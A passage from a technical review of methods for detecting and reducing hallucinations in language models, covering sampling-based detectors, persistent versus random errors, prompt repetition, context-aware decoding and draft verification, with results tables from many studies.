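It is also unclear what the 0.722 measures. The score averages attention over all the input tokens, and each token's attention weights over the tokens before it add up to 1. With an input of 500 tokens, the average can't exceed 0.002, so by the published formula attention hardly affects the score. On all the test sets combined, the attention variant with the best results on most models beat semantic entropy by only 0.003 to 0.045, depending on the model.

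### How far the test sets drive the result

All three reading sets tend to produce errors that a model repeats across its answers. When a passage contradicts itself by giving two names, a model that overlooks the contradiction may choose the same name each time. When a passage conflicts with common knowledge, the model's error is typically to give the fact it remembers. A passage that lacks the answer often contains something that resembles one. None of the sets isolates ordinary misreading, where the passage states the answer plainly but the model takes its answer from the wrong line.

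The knowledge sets favour errors that vary, since obscure details and invented species leave a model little to do but guess. Neither set focuses on common misconceptions. The experiment therefore mostly compared the top right of this table with the bottom left:

| | Wrong answers vary | Wrong answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading error** | The model wavers between two dates in the report | The model takes 1978 from the wrong line every time |
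| **Knowledge error** | The model guesses a different birthday each time | The model repeats a misconception |

Other benchmarks help to fill in the rest. In the OpenHalDet comparison, Li and colleagues used five samples per question. These are their AUROC figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test set | Task | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Closed-book trivia | 0.92 | 0.71 |
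| TruthfulQA | Closed-book, common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth | Answers from retrieved text | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| XSum | Summaries | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Errors in tasks that supply a text were harder to detect than errors about trivia, as Hajji and colleagues would predict. But errors about common misconceptions, which are also knowledge errors, were about as hard to detect as errors in tasks that supply a text. SelfCheckGPT also did clearly better than guessing on all four datasets that supply a text.

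In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. With the same Llama model, semantic entropy scored 0.752 on DROP, a set of questions about passages, and 0.528 on ScientistQA, where the model has to recall which of two scientists fits a description. Many DROP questions involve counting or subtraction, and faulty arithmetic may well give a different result each time. ScientistQA has only two candidates per question, so the wrong answers can't vary.

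*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) used a different measure of uncertainty, token entropy, which is how undecided the model is about each next word within a single answer. Across 2,000 answers drawn from retrieved passages, token entropy had a correlation of 0.85 with hallucination. However, 67 of 100 sampled failures with high entropy came from the search returning a related passage with contradictory facts, so the result shows little about how well token entropy detects misreading.

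How well these detectors work therefore depends more on whether errors repeat than on whether they are reading or knowledge errors. Reading errors may repeat more often, but that depends on the documents. Before relying on semantic entropy, a tester can collect known errors the model has made on the documents, rerun each prompt ten times and count how many errors come back every time.

### Persistent and random errors

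Rerunning the same prompt shows only the effect of random word choice. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the prompt as well. They gave 16 older models eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and shuffled the answer options or the worked examples, or paraphrased the text. Accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did, which they call prompt multiplicity. They measure it in two ways:

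- **Ambiguity** is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.
- **Self-consistency**, in a different sense from majority voting, is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produce the same answer to a question.

If the second figure is at least 0.8, they treat a wrong answer as a persistent error. If it is below 0.8, they classify the answer as random, even if the standard prompt happens to give the right one.

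Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in ambiguity. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right, but their ambiguity was 60.5% and 31.0%, respectively. One question describes a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were in a different order, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would reveal Llama3-8B's uncertainty but would make Llama3-8B-Instruct's error look like knowledge.

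Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors detect consistency, not correctness, but their data support a weaker claim. They tested four detectors on each of three benchmarks. The average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, and between right and wrong answers in six. On one benchmark, the detector modelled on SelfCheckGPT separated right from wrong answers more clearly than consistent from inconsistent ones.

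Retrieval changes the mix of errors. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, more answers became consistently right. Many persistent errors became random, and a smaller number of random errors became persistent. The main reason seems to be that rewording a question can bring up a different passage, since search results varied most for the questions with random answers.

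Comparing several answers should make more of the remaining errors detectable, but only if the system repeats the search for each answer. If it retrieves the wrong company's page once and then samples ten answers, all ten will probably give that company's founding year. Rewording the question and searching again each time may bring up the right page in some runs, so that the answers disagree. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, calculate entropy over answers to reworded questions and report better detection than strong existing methods on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

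Persistent errors may make up a growing share of errors as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the first answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors on closed-book questions, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones. Semantic entropy detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 and self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.36–0.54. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost automatically from the definition, because errors that never vary have an entropy of about zero.

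Unanimous errors are common enough to matter in medicine. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a question-answering system that samples eight answers and searches for evidence when they disagree. On the benchmark MedQA, the first eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

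Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and vote again. Across their tests, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. A changed vote is therefore only a weak warning sign. Even at the most favourable of these rates, about 27 of the 100 wrong votes on MedQA would change and 73 would not, while about 21 of the 646 correct votes would also change.

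### A guarantee for tasks with a supplied text

In case B, a vote among ten answers is right only about 15% of the time, but at least one of the ten is right 97% of the time. A judge that could recognise it would do far better than a vote. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, turn this into a guarantee for tasks with a fixed text and one clearly correct answer, such as finding a date in a contract. If each run is right with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then:

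P(all *N* answers are wrong) = (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A judge model then examines each answer. Let *s* be the probability that it accepts a right answer and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The procedure ends without an answer if the judge rejects everything:

P(no answer accepted) = (1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*)ᴺ

To filter out wrong answers that the judge has accepted, *K* further judge calls vote on each accepted answer. Let *S* and *F* be the probabilities that a majority of them accepts a right answer and a wrong one. The software picks at random from the answers that pass both stages, so:

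P(chosen answer is wrong) = (1 − *p*)*fF* / (*psS* + (1 − *p*)*fF*)

If *f* is below one half, *F* shrinks exponentially as *K* grows. In case B, with a judge that is right 75% of the time, the chosen answer is wrong 44% of the time after the first stage and about 1% of the time after 17 more votes.

Rautenberg and Schippkus assume that runs are independent if each starts with an empty conversation. This is reasonable for one fixed prompt, because each run is sampled separately. But *p*, the chance that a run gives the right answer, then describes that prompt and not the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model extracts the right date from 600 of 1,000 contracts. If it had a 60% chance on every contract, ten runs would almost always include a right answer for each one. But if it always reads the same 600 correctly and misreads the other 400, ten runs produce no right answer for those 400.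 If the chance of a right answer is 1%, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

The judge's errors matter in the same way. Suppose a judge accepts all correct answers, but misreads a quarter of the documents and accepts every wrong answer about them. Its average false acceptance rate is still 25%, but more votes don't help because each one repeats the same misreading. If the answers are distributed as in case B, about 18% of the chosen answers are wrong.

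Rautenberg and Schippkus couldn't have found this problem in their experiments, because their judge's errors were independent by design. They asked Qwen3-4B for the sixth, seventh or eighth word of a short sentence, which it got right in 33–59% of runs, depending on the task. The judge was a program that started from the correct verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time. The results of 10,000 trials matched the formulas.

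The same model often writes the answers and judges them. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether their own output had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often tended to repeat more of the clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed in another dataset. This is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent evidence, although a correlation across ten models doesn't show that self-agreement causes mistakes.

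A judge from another model family should share fewer errors with the model it checks. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Those were closed-book questions, however. When two models read the same document, a confusing table or an ambiguous sentence could mislead both, so the overlap may be larger for reading errors.

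## Making the model read the text again

Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model misreads the annual report in the same way every time. A user can instead put the report into the prompt twice, or a developer can increase the report's influence on each word of the answer.

### What a second copy changes

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the report comes before the question, the question can't affect how the model represents the report. The model can still look back at the opening year when it writes its answer.

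Now suppose the prompt contains the report, the question, the report again and the question again. The tokens in the second copy of the report can draw on the first copy of the question, so the model can process "1987" as a possible answer. They can also draw on sentences later in the report.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. They ran ten tests on each model: three multiple-choice benchmarks in two layouts each, two sets of maths problems and two tasks with lists. They instructed the models to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1),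 but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant losses.

Repeating the prompt produced large gains on the list tasks. In one of them, the model reads 50 names and is then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% of these questions right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. With one copy, the model reads the whole list before it reaches the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length doesn't explain the gains. A third copy often produced another large gain on the list tasks.

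Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Chance alone would produce one or two wins and one or two losses. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a model's reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt. The method is therefore mainly useful when a model answers without reasoning. It doesn't make those answers longer, and it usually causes no noticeable delay, because a model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

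### Reading or recall?

The multiple-choice results suggest that the benefit comes from better reading. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. The order affects whether the model has processed the question by the time it reaches the options, but not which facts it has stored. The list tasks are further evidence, since the answer is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall it.

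Better reading could still help a model recall facts. One benchmark question asks which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound, and answering it requires some chemistry the model has already learned. The model may retrieve the right fact more easily once it has related the options to the question. The experiment therefore shows that repeating the text can help without adding knowledge, but it does not show that recall stays the same.

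It also doesn't test the most relevant cases. None of the benchmarks covers questions about long documents, passages that contradict the model's memory, or unsupported claims in summaries. Nor is there a closed-book test with open answers to compare with a reading test. A tester could fill part of this gap by running the altered-fact step of the diagnostic procedure with one copy of the prompt and then with two. Very long documents would remain a problem, because the Claude models responded more slowly to long repeated prompts, and a document that takes up more than half of the context window doesn't fit twice.

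### Earlier tests of rereading

The idea goes back at least to Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompt gives the question, adds "Read the question again:" and repeats the question, usually followed by an instruction to think step by step. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of Llama-2-70B from 49.7% to 56.7% and that of an early GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, from 59.0% to 61.6%. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the experiments, but when the prompt had no step-by-step instruction, repeating the question lowered its score on algebra problems from 63.8% to 59.5%. Results were best with two or three readings and got worse with more.

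Xu and colleagues also looked at attention in Llama-2. When the model processed a word in the second copy, it gave clear weight to words that came later in the question, which it could reach only through the first copy. This shows that the model attended to later words this way, but not that doing so caused the better scores.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) repeated the test with six models and 750 hand-checked tasks. It found a significant improvement for the two Llama 3 models but not for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the original gains averaged less than three percentage points, and the replication could easily miss an effect of that size. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gained 2 points but would have needed roughly 3.5 for the result to be significant. Leviathan and colleagues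 used a test that compares results on the same question under both prompts, which can detect smaller differences.

The results in *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) are harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions about passages, repeating only the question, up to five times. Averaged across their published scores, accuracy with five copies of the question instead of one went from 73.7% to 73.5% when the models had the passage, and from 39.6% to 40.5% without it. None of the differences was significant.

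The attention explanation would predict the open-book result, because all the copies of the question came after the passage, so the model still processed the passage without the question. However, Shaier and colleagues also put the question on both sides of the passage. By the same explanation, the model should then have done better, because it had the question while it processed the passage. Average accuracy was 73.1%, slightly lower than with the question only at the end.

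The type of question may explain the difference. To find the 25th name, a model has to keep count as it reads the list, so it helps to know the task in advance. To find a date that a passage states plainly, it may only need to look back after reading the question. If so, repetition should help more with counting, comparing and tracking than with simple lookups. Nobody has tested this by asking both kinds of question about the same passages.

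### Repeating one sentence

In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared five kinds of insertion, each placed after one sentence of a text at a time: blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the same model, and an explanation by GPT-5.4-Mini. The questions came from medical exams, five school and professional subjects, and a fact-checking dataset.

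For each insertion, they counted how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it broke. These are some of the results on the medical questions:

| Model | Unchanged text | Blank space | Repeated sentence | Corrected by repetition | Broken by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 21.2% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| Llama 8B | 53.6% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 3.9% | 14.4% |
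| Gemma 27B | 67.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 73.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

OLMo scored three points higher with the sentence repeated, but this looks more like different guesses than better reading. Blank space in place of the repetition raised the score slightly more. The original score was close to chance, and repeating the sentence changed the model's answer in more than a third of cases.

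Yu and colleagues designed a test to detect such reshuffling. For every question, they measured how far the model was from changing its verdict:

*m* = log *p*(right option) − log *p*(most likely wrong option)

The model is correct if *m* is positive. The test compared each method with 1,000 random versions of its results, which kept the size of every change in *m* but randomly set whether it helped or hurt. A method passed if it corrected more answers than almost all of these versions without also making unusually many correct answers wrong. Repeating a sentence passed in 4 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the same number as blank space. Explanations from GPT-5.4-Mini passed in 8. The model had been nearly undecided on most of the answers that changed.

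This is strong evidence against repeating single sentences, but weak evidence against repeating a whole prompt. The question still came after the text, so repeating a sentence didn't let the model process the text after seeing the question. Yu and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets whose texts don't state the answer. A model that fails on these datasets often lacks medical or legal knowledge, which an explanation can supply but a repeated sentence can't. The researchers scored fixed answer options and tested no reasoning models.

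Their warning applies to the smaller multiple-choice gains that Leviathan and colleagues report. An undirected disturbance can raise accuracy if more wrong answers than right ones are close to changing, and the gain would pass an ordinary significance test. Such a disturbance can't explain the list results, because random changes would almost never turn a wrong name into the 25th of 50 names.

### Giving the text more weight during generation

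Developers who can see the score of every possible next word can increase the influence of a text without repeating it. Methods that do this change only the final scores, unlike the head and direction interventions described earlier, which change the model's internal activity. The best-known method is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*.

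CAD runs the model with and without the supplied text at every step. Let *z*₁ be a word's score with the text, *z*₀ its score without it and α the strength of the adjustment. The new score is:

*z* = (1 + α)*z*₁ − α*z*₀

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies *p*₁ by (*p*₁/*p*₀)^α, which favors words that the text made more likely, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 0, the probabilities stay the same.

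Suppose that a model has a false opening year, 1978, in its weights, while the annual report gives 1987. With only three candidate years, treated as single tokens, and α = 1, the calculation is:

| Invented data | 1987 | 1978 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the report (*p*₁) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Without the report (*p*₀) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| *p*₁² / *p*₀ | 3.20 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| After CAD | 89% | 9% | 2% |

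The report had made 1987 eight times as likely, but the remembered year was still more likely. CAD corrects this memory override by removing the advantage the remembered year had from memory.

CAD makes other misreadings worse. Suppose the model has no stored year and, without the report, assigns equal probability to 1978, 1987 and 1991. With the report, it assigns 60% to 1978, because it attends mostly to the wrong line, 30% to 1987 and 10% to 1991. CAD then raises the probability of 1978 to 78%, because the wrong year also came from the text.

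Shi and colleagues tested CAD on questions with an ordinary passage (NQ), on the same kind of questions with the answer in the passage replaced by another name (NQ-Swap), and on instructions to end a proverb with an unusual word (MemoTrap). In MemoTrap, for instance, the model must end "Better late than" with "early". These are the scores without and with CAD:

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ | NQ-Swap |
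|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8% → 50.6% | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0% → 88.7% | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

LLaMA-30B improved a lot, but more than 60% of the time it still didn't answer with the name in the altered passage. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, already used the text far more and improved much less. Its score on unaltered passages fell slightly, which Shi and colleagues attribute to earlier training on the same dataset. *Three Regimes* found that many current models follow a supplied statement almost every time by default, so there are probably fewer cases where their memory overrides the text and CAD could correct them.

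### Boosting words from the source

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler adjustment borrowed from watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in generated text by favouring certain words. Their method, CFB, adds a bonus to every token that appears in the source:

*z* = *z*₁ + δ if the token is in the source, and *z* = *z*₁ otherwise

The static version uses the same δ throughout. The context-aware version raises δ when the text has a larger effect on the model's prediction. A token-aware version also gives larger bonuses to tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

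In the invented example, a bonus of 1 would raise the probability of 1987 from 40% to about 64% if neither 1978 nor 1991 appears in the report. If 1978 also appears there, perhaps as the year of the founder's first patent, the static version gives both years the same bonus regardless of their relevance, and 1978 stays ahead.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. AdaCAD is a version of CAD that adjusts α according to how much the two predictions differ. The summary columns use FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the other columns show the share of correct answers. In NQ-Synth, the passage supports or adds to what the model knows.

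| Method | CNN/DM summaries | XSum summaries | NQ-Synth | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.6 | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Static CFB | 95.2 | 66.3 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Context-aware CFB | 97.2 | 66.9 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Token-aware CFB | 94.3 | 55.3 | 73.4% | 32.4% |

CFB did well on summaries and on passages that fit the model's knowledge, but far worse than AdaCAD when a passage contradicted that knowledge. The formula suggests this is because CFB makes words in the source more likely but doesn't penalise what the model strongly remembers, whereas CAD and AdaCAD penalise whatever the model would have written without the text. Zhang and colleagues compare their method only with other adjusted decoders in these tests, so the table doesn't show how much any of them improved on ordinary generation.

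Three human annotators, however, rated token-aware CFB higher for faithfulness on answers from CNN/DM and NQ-Swap, giving it an average of 4.31 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for CAD. Half of the sampled questions came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD was more than twice as accurate as CFB for all three models. The published averages combine the two tasks, so CFB's lead may come from the CNN/DM summaries.

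### When the text is wrong or beside the point

If the company actually opened in 1978 and the report's 1987 is a misprint, the numbers in the CAD example stay the same, so CAD raises the probability of the false answer from 40% to 89%. The formula measures how much the text changes a prediction, and a false statement can change it as much as a true one. Huang makes the same point about a passage with a wrong date, where contrasting the predictions can increase both faithfulness and factual error on the same example.

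The NQ-Swap results are direct evidence of this. The names substituted into the text are false answers to the questions, so LLaMA-30B's improvement from 9.6% to 37.7% means it gave the false answer almost four times as often.

CAD can cause errors even when the text contains no false answer. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China. Without a text, the model correctly answered 1 January 1979. Given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978 but not the date of normalisation, it answered 1978, both with ordinary generation and with CAD.

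In another example, the passage correctly said that Michael Gambon took over as Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died. The model answered Gambon with and without the passage, but with CAD it named Richard Harris, the first actor. Invented probabilities show how this can happen. If Gambon has a 90% chance both with and without the passage, while the passage raises Harris from 0.5% to 8%, then *p*₁²/*p*₀ is 0.90 for Gambon and 1.28 for Harris. Gambon gets no boost from CAD because his probability was already as high without the passage, while Harris gets a large boost from a small increase.

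Tao and Agrawal propose a gate that selects which prediction to use at each token. It uses the model's prediction without the text if that prediction is confident and similar to the one with the text. Otherwise it normally uses the prediction with the text, and it applies a contrastive method such as CAD to only 1–2% of tokens. On 900 selected questions, adding the gate to CAD raised average accuracy by 26 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

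The selection made this task easier. The model could already answer two-thirds of those questions confidently without a text, and the experimenters had also tuned the gate on such questions. On 100 questions that were not selected this way and had misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B got 50 right without the passage, 29 with it, and 31 with both the passage and the gate. A clear false statement also changes the prediction greatly, so the gate will tend to follow it.

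Huang recommends testing these methods separately on correct passages, misleading passages and passages without the answer. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison of seven techniques on 11 models in *CUB*. They left out CAD but tested two related decoders, prompts, fine-tuning and PH3, the method that removes attention heads. A model scored a point for giving the answer in a relevant passage, even if the passage was false. When the passage was irrelevant, the model scored a point for keeping the answer it had given without a passage.

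No technique did well both when a passage contradicted the model's memory and when a passage was irrelevant. PH3, set to favour the text, helped with contradictory passages but made the model easier to distract with irrelevant ones. A decoder designed to resist irrelevant text had the opposite effect. On questions with Wikipedia passages, each technique's gains and losses largely cancelled out on average.

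Simple test material also made the techniques look better than they were. Prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 brought nearly every model close to a perfect score on one-sentence false facts, but brought no comparable improvement on Wikipedia passages or on real claims with evidence from the web. Hagström and colleagues used only single passages of ordinary length, so they did not test the techniques on something like a full annual report, with several dates and only one relevant line.

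## Checking a finished draft

In a verification pass, a model checks and revises a finished draft, whereas repeating a text and adjusting word scores both take effect during writing. The checking model can compare the draft with its own memory, the supplied text, or new evidence such as a search result, a database record or a calculation.

A check can correct only the errors that its evidence reveals. If a model has learned the wrong opening year for the company, checking from memory will probably produce the same year, while checking against the annual report would correct it.

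### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known check from memory. Their example is a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. The model writes a draft, which lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It turns the draft into questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
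3. It answers each question separately: Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It revises the list, which now includes Trump but not Clinton or Bloomberg.

The model had stored Clinton's birthplace but didn't use it when it wrote the list. When asked directly, it gave the right answer. In the third step, the better versions of the method hide the draft from the model, because a model that sees its own false claim tends to repeat it.

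Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. On 56 list questions like this one, the share of listed names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from an average of 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Across all 56 lists, correct names fell from about 33 to about 21, so the check discarded roughly a third of them.

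The results were better on 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of expected answers that the model gave rose from 38% to 46%, so the method added right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

### When a second attempt makes answers worse

A simpler approach is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without giving the models any outside feedback:

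| Correct answers | First attempt | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and their wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards another option. GPT-4's accuracy fell much less. It answered only 200 questions per test, so its four-point drop after the first maths review amounts to eight questions.

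Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. But guessing repeatedly at multiple-choice questions would also raise the score if the guessing stopped at the right answer.

These results are consistent with those for Chain-of-Verification. A question about one birthplace is easier to answer than a request for a whole list, so the model is more likely to recall the fact, whereas a general request to find mistakes doesn't make the problem any easier.

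### Facts the model never learned

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested both kinds of self-check on newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Their 528 prompts asked for facts such as a drug's molecular formula, a crystal's space group (a classification of its symmetry) or a compound's formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements). They also tried a program that compares each value with a scientific database and gives the model the recorded value if the two disagree. The table shows how many of the values that the models stated were wrong:

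| | No check | Self-critique | Chain-of-Verification | Database check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | within one point | 18.8% | 4% |
| Space group | 5.8% | within one point | 6.0% | no significant change |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 38% | 29.5% | 24% |

For formation energy, self-critique corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong. The grading program misread some minus signs. Only the 29.5% figure is adjusted for this, so part of the increase to 38% may come from grading errors.

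Chain-of-Verification probably helped so little because the models had never learned many of these facts. They made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for recently reported ones. Asking a more specific question can't produce a formula that the model never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about engineering, where Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer if it doesn't use outside data.

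### Training a model to check itself

A model that can't supply the missing fact can still learn to abstain. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with trivia questions. In each training example, the model answers a question, then answers a related question without seeing its first answer, and uses this second answer to try the original question again. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question, and if they conflict, the example ends with an abstention. The training skips false answers in the examples so that the model doesn't learn them.

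These are closed-book results on trivia questions, with the net score calculated as right answers minus wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 65.1 |
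| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 64.9 |

All three models gave fewer false answers, but none gave more right ones. They mainly replaced false answers with abstentions, and they also abstained on some questions they had answered correctly before. For Gemma, those questions made up 4.8 of the 16.0 points. Llama lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, so its net score hardly changed. The training would help Llama's users only if a false answer does more harm than a right one does good.

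Altinisik and colleagues kept only training examples in which the check confirmed a right answer or rejected a wrong one. They discarded those in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. The training data therefore contains no examples of persistent errors, such as common misconceptions, which were also the hardest to detect by sampling several answers.

### Checking a summary against its source

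When the user supplies a text, the model can compare its draft with that text instead of relying on memory. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tried this with five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received the source and its own summary, with instructions to look for inaccuracies, unjustified statements and missing key claims. It then wrote a revised summary. Human raters compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, using 120 documents:

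| Share of comparisons that the human summary won | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model summary | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Model listed key claims and evidence first | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Model revised its draft | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Revision reduced the human advantage in faithfulness by four points, but with only 120 documents, that difference could be due to chance. Listing the key claims before writing did almost as well on faithfulness and better on informativeness, so a second pass may not be worthwhile.

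Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to delete content they are unsure about during revision, sometimes at the expense of coverage. The averages don't show an overall loss, since the models also did slightly better on informativeness, but a tester should still check whether revising a summary has removed important claims.

More specific feedback can improve coverage, though it sometimes reduces accuracy. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about a summary and answer them from the source. A conflict between the source's answer and the summary's indicates an error, and the model then revises the summary using the source's answer. The method also uses questions about the source to find those that can't be answered from the summary.

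The average consistency score across all summaries changed by −5.9% to +6.7%, depending on the dataset. On scientific papers, coverage rose by 10.2% but consistency fell by 5.9%. The procedure adds missing material before it corrects inconsistencies, so the additions may have introduced new errors.

The method looks much better on summaries that started with low consistency scores, raising those scores by 28–47%. Part of this gain probably comes from selecting summaries with low scores, because some scored low only due to the questions the checker happened to ask and would tend to score higher on a second measurement. The same checking method also supplied both the feedback and the final score, so a model could raise its score without becoming equally more faithful. In a separate comparison, the checker's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for summaries of scientific papers but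 only 0.12 for summaries of long government reports.

### A test with planted errors

Planting errors tests a check more directly, because the tester knows what it should find. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) used 100 news summaries. In 57 of them, small edits had introduced an error, such as a wrong name, date or quantity. The other 43 were faithful.

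One system splits a summary into claims and collects evidence from the source article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model edits the claim.

The faithful summaries kept their factuality score of 99 out of 100. But the score for summaries with planted errors rose only from 67 to 69, so the system must have left most of the errors in place. When Xie and Ni used Llama-3.3-70B as the third model, the system made no edits.

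Two features of the design may explain this. The judges receive only the first 2,000 characters of the article, so they can miss evidence near its end. The system also requires the judges to agree before it changes a claim, which protects correct claims but lets errors through. If one judge gives a claim a score of 1 (certainly false) and the other gives it 0 (no contradiction), the average is exactly 0.5 and the system leaves the claim unchanged.

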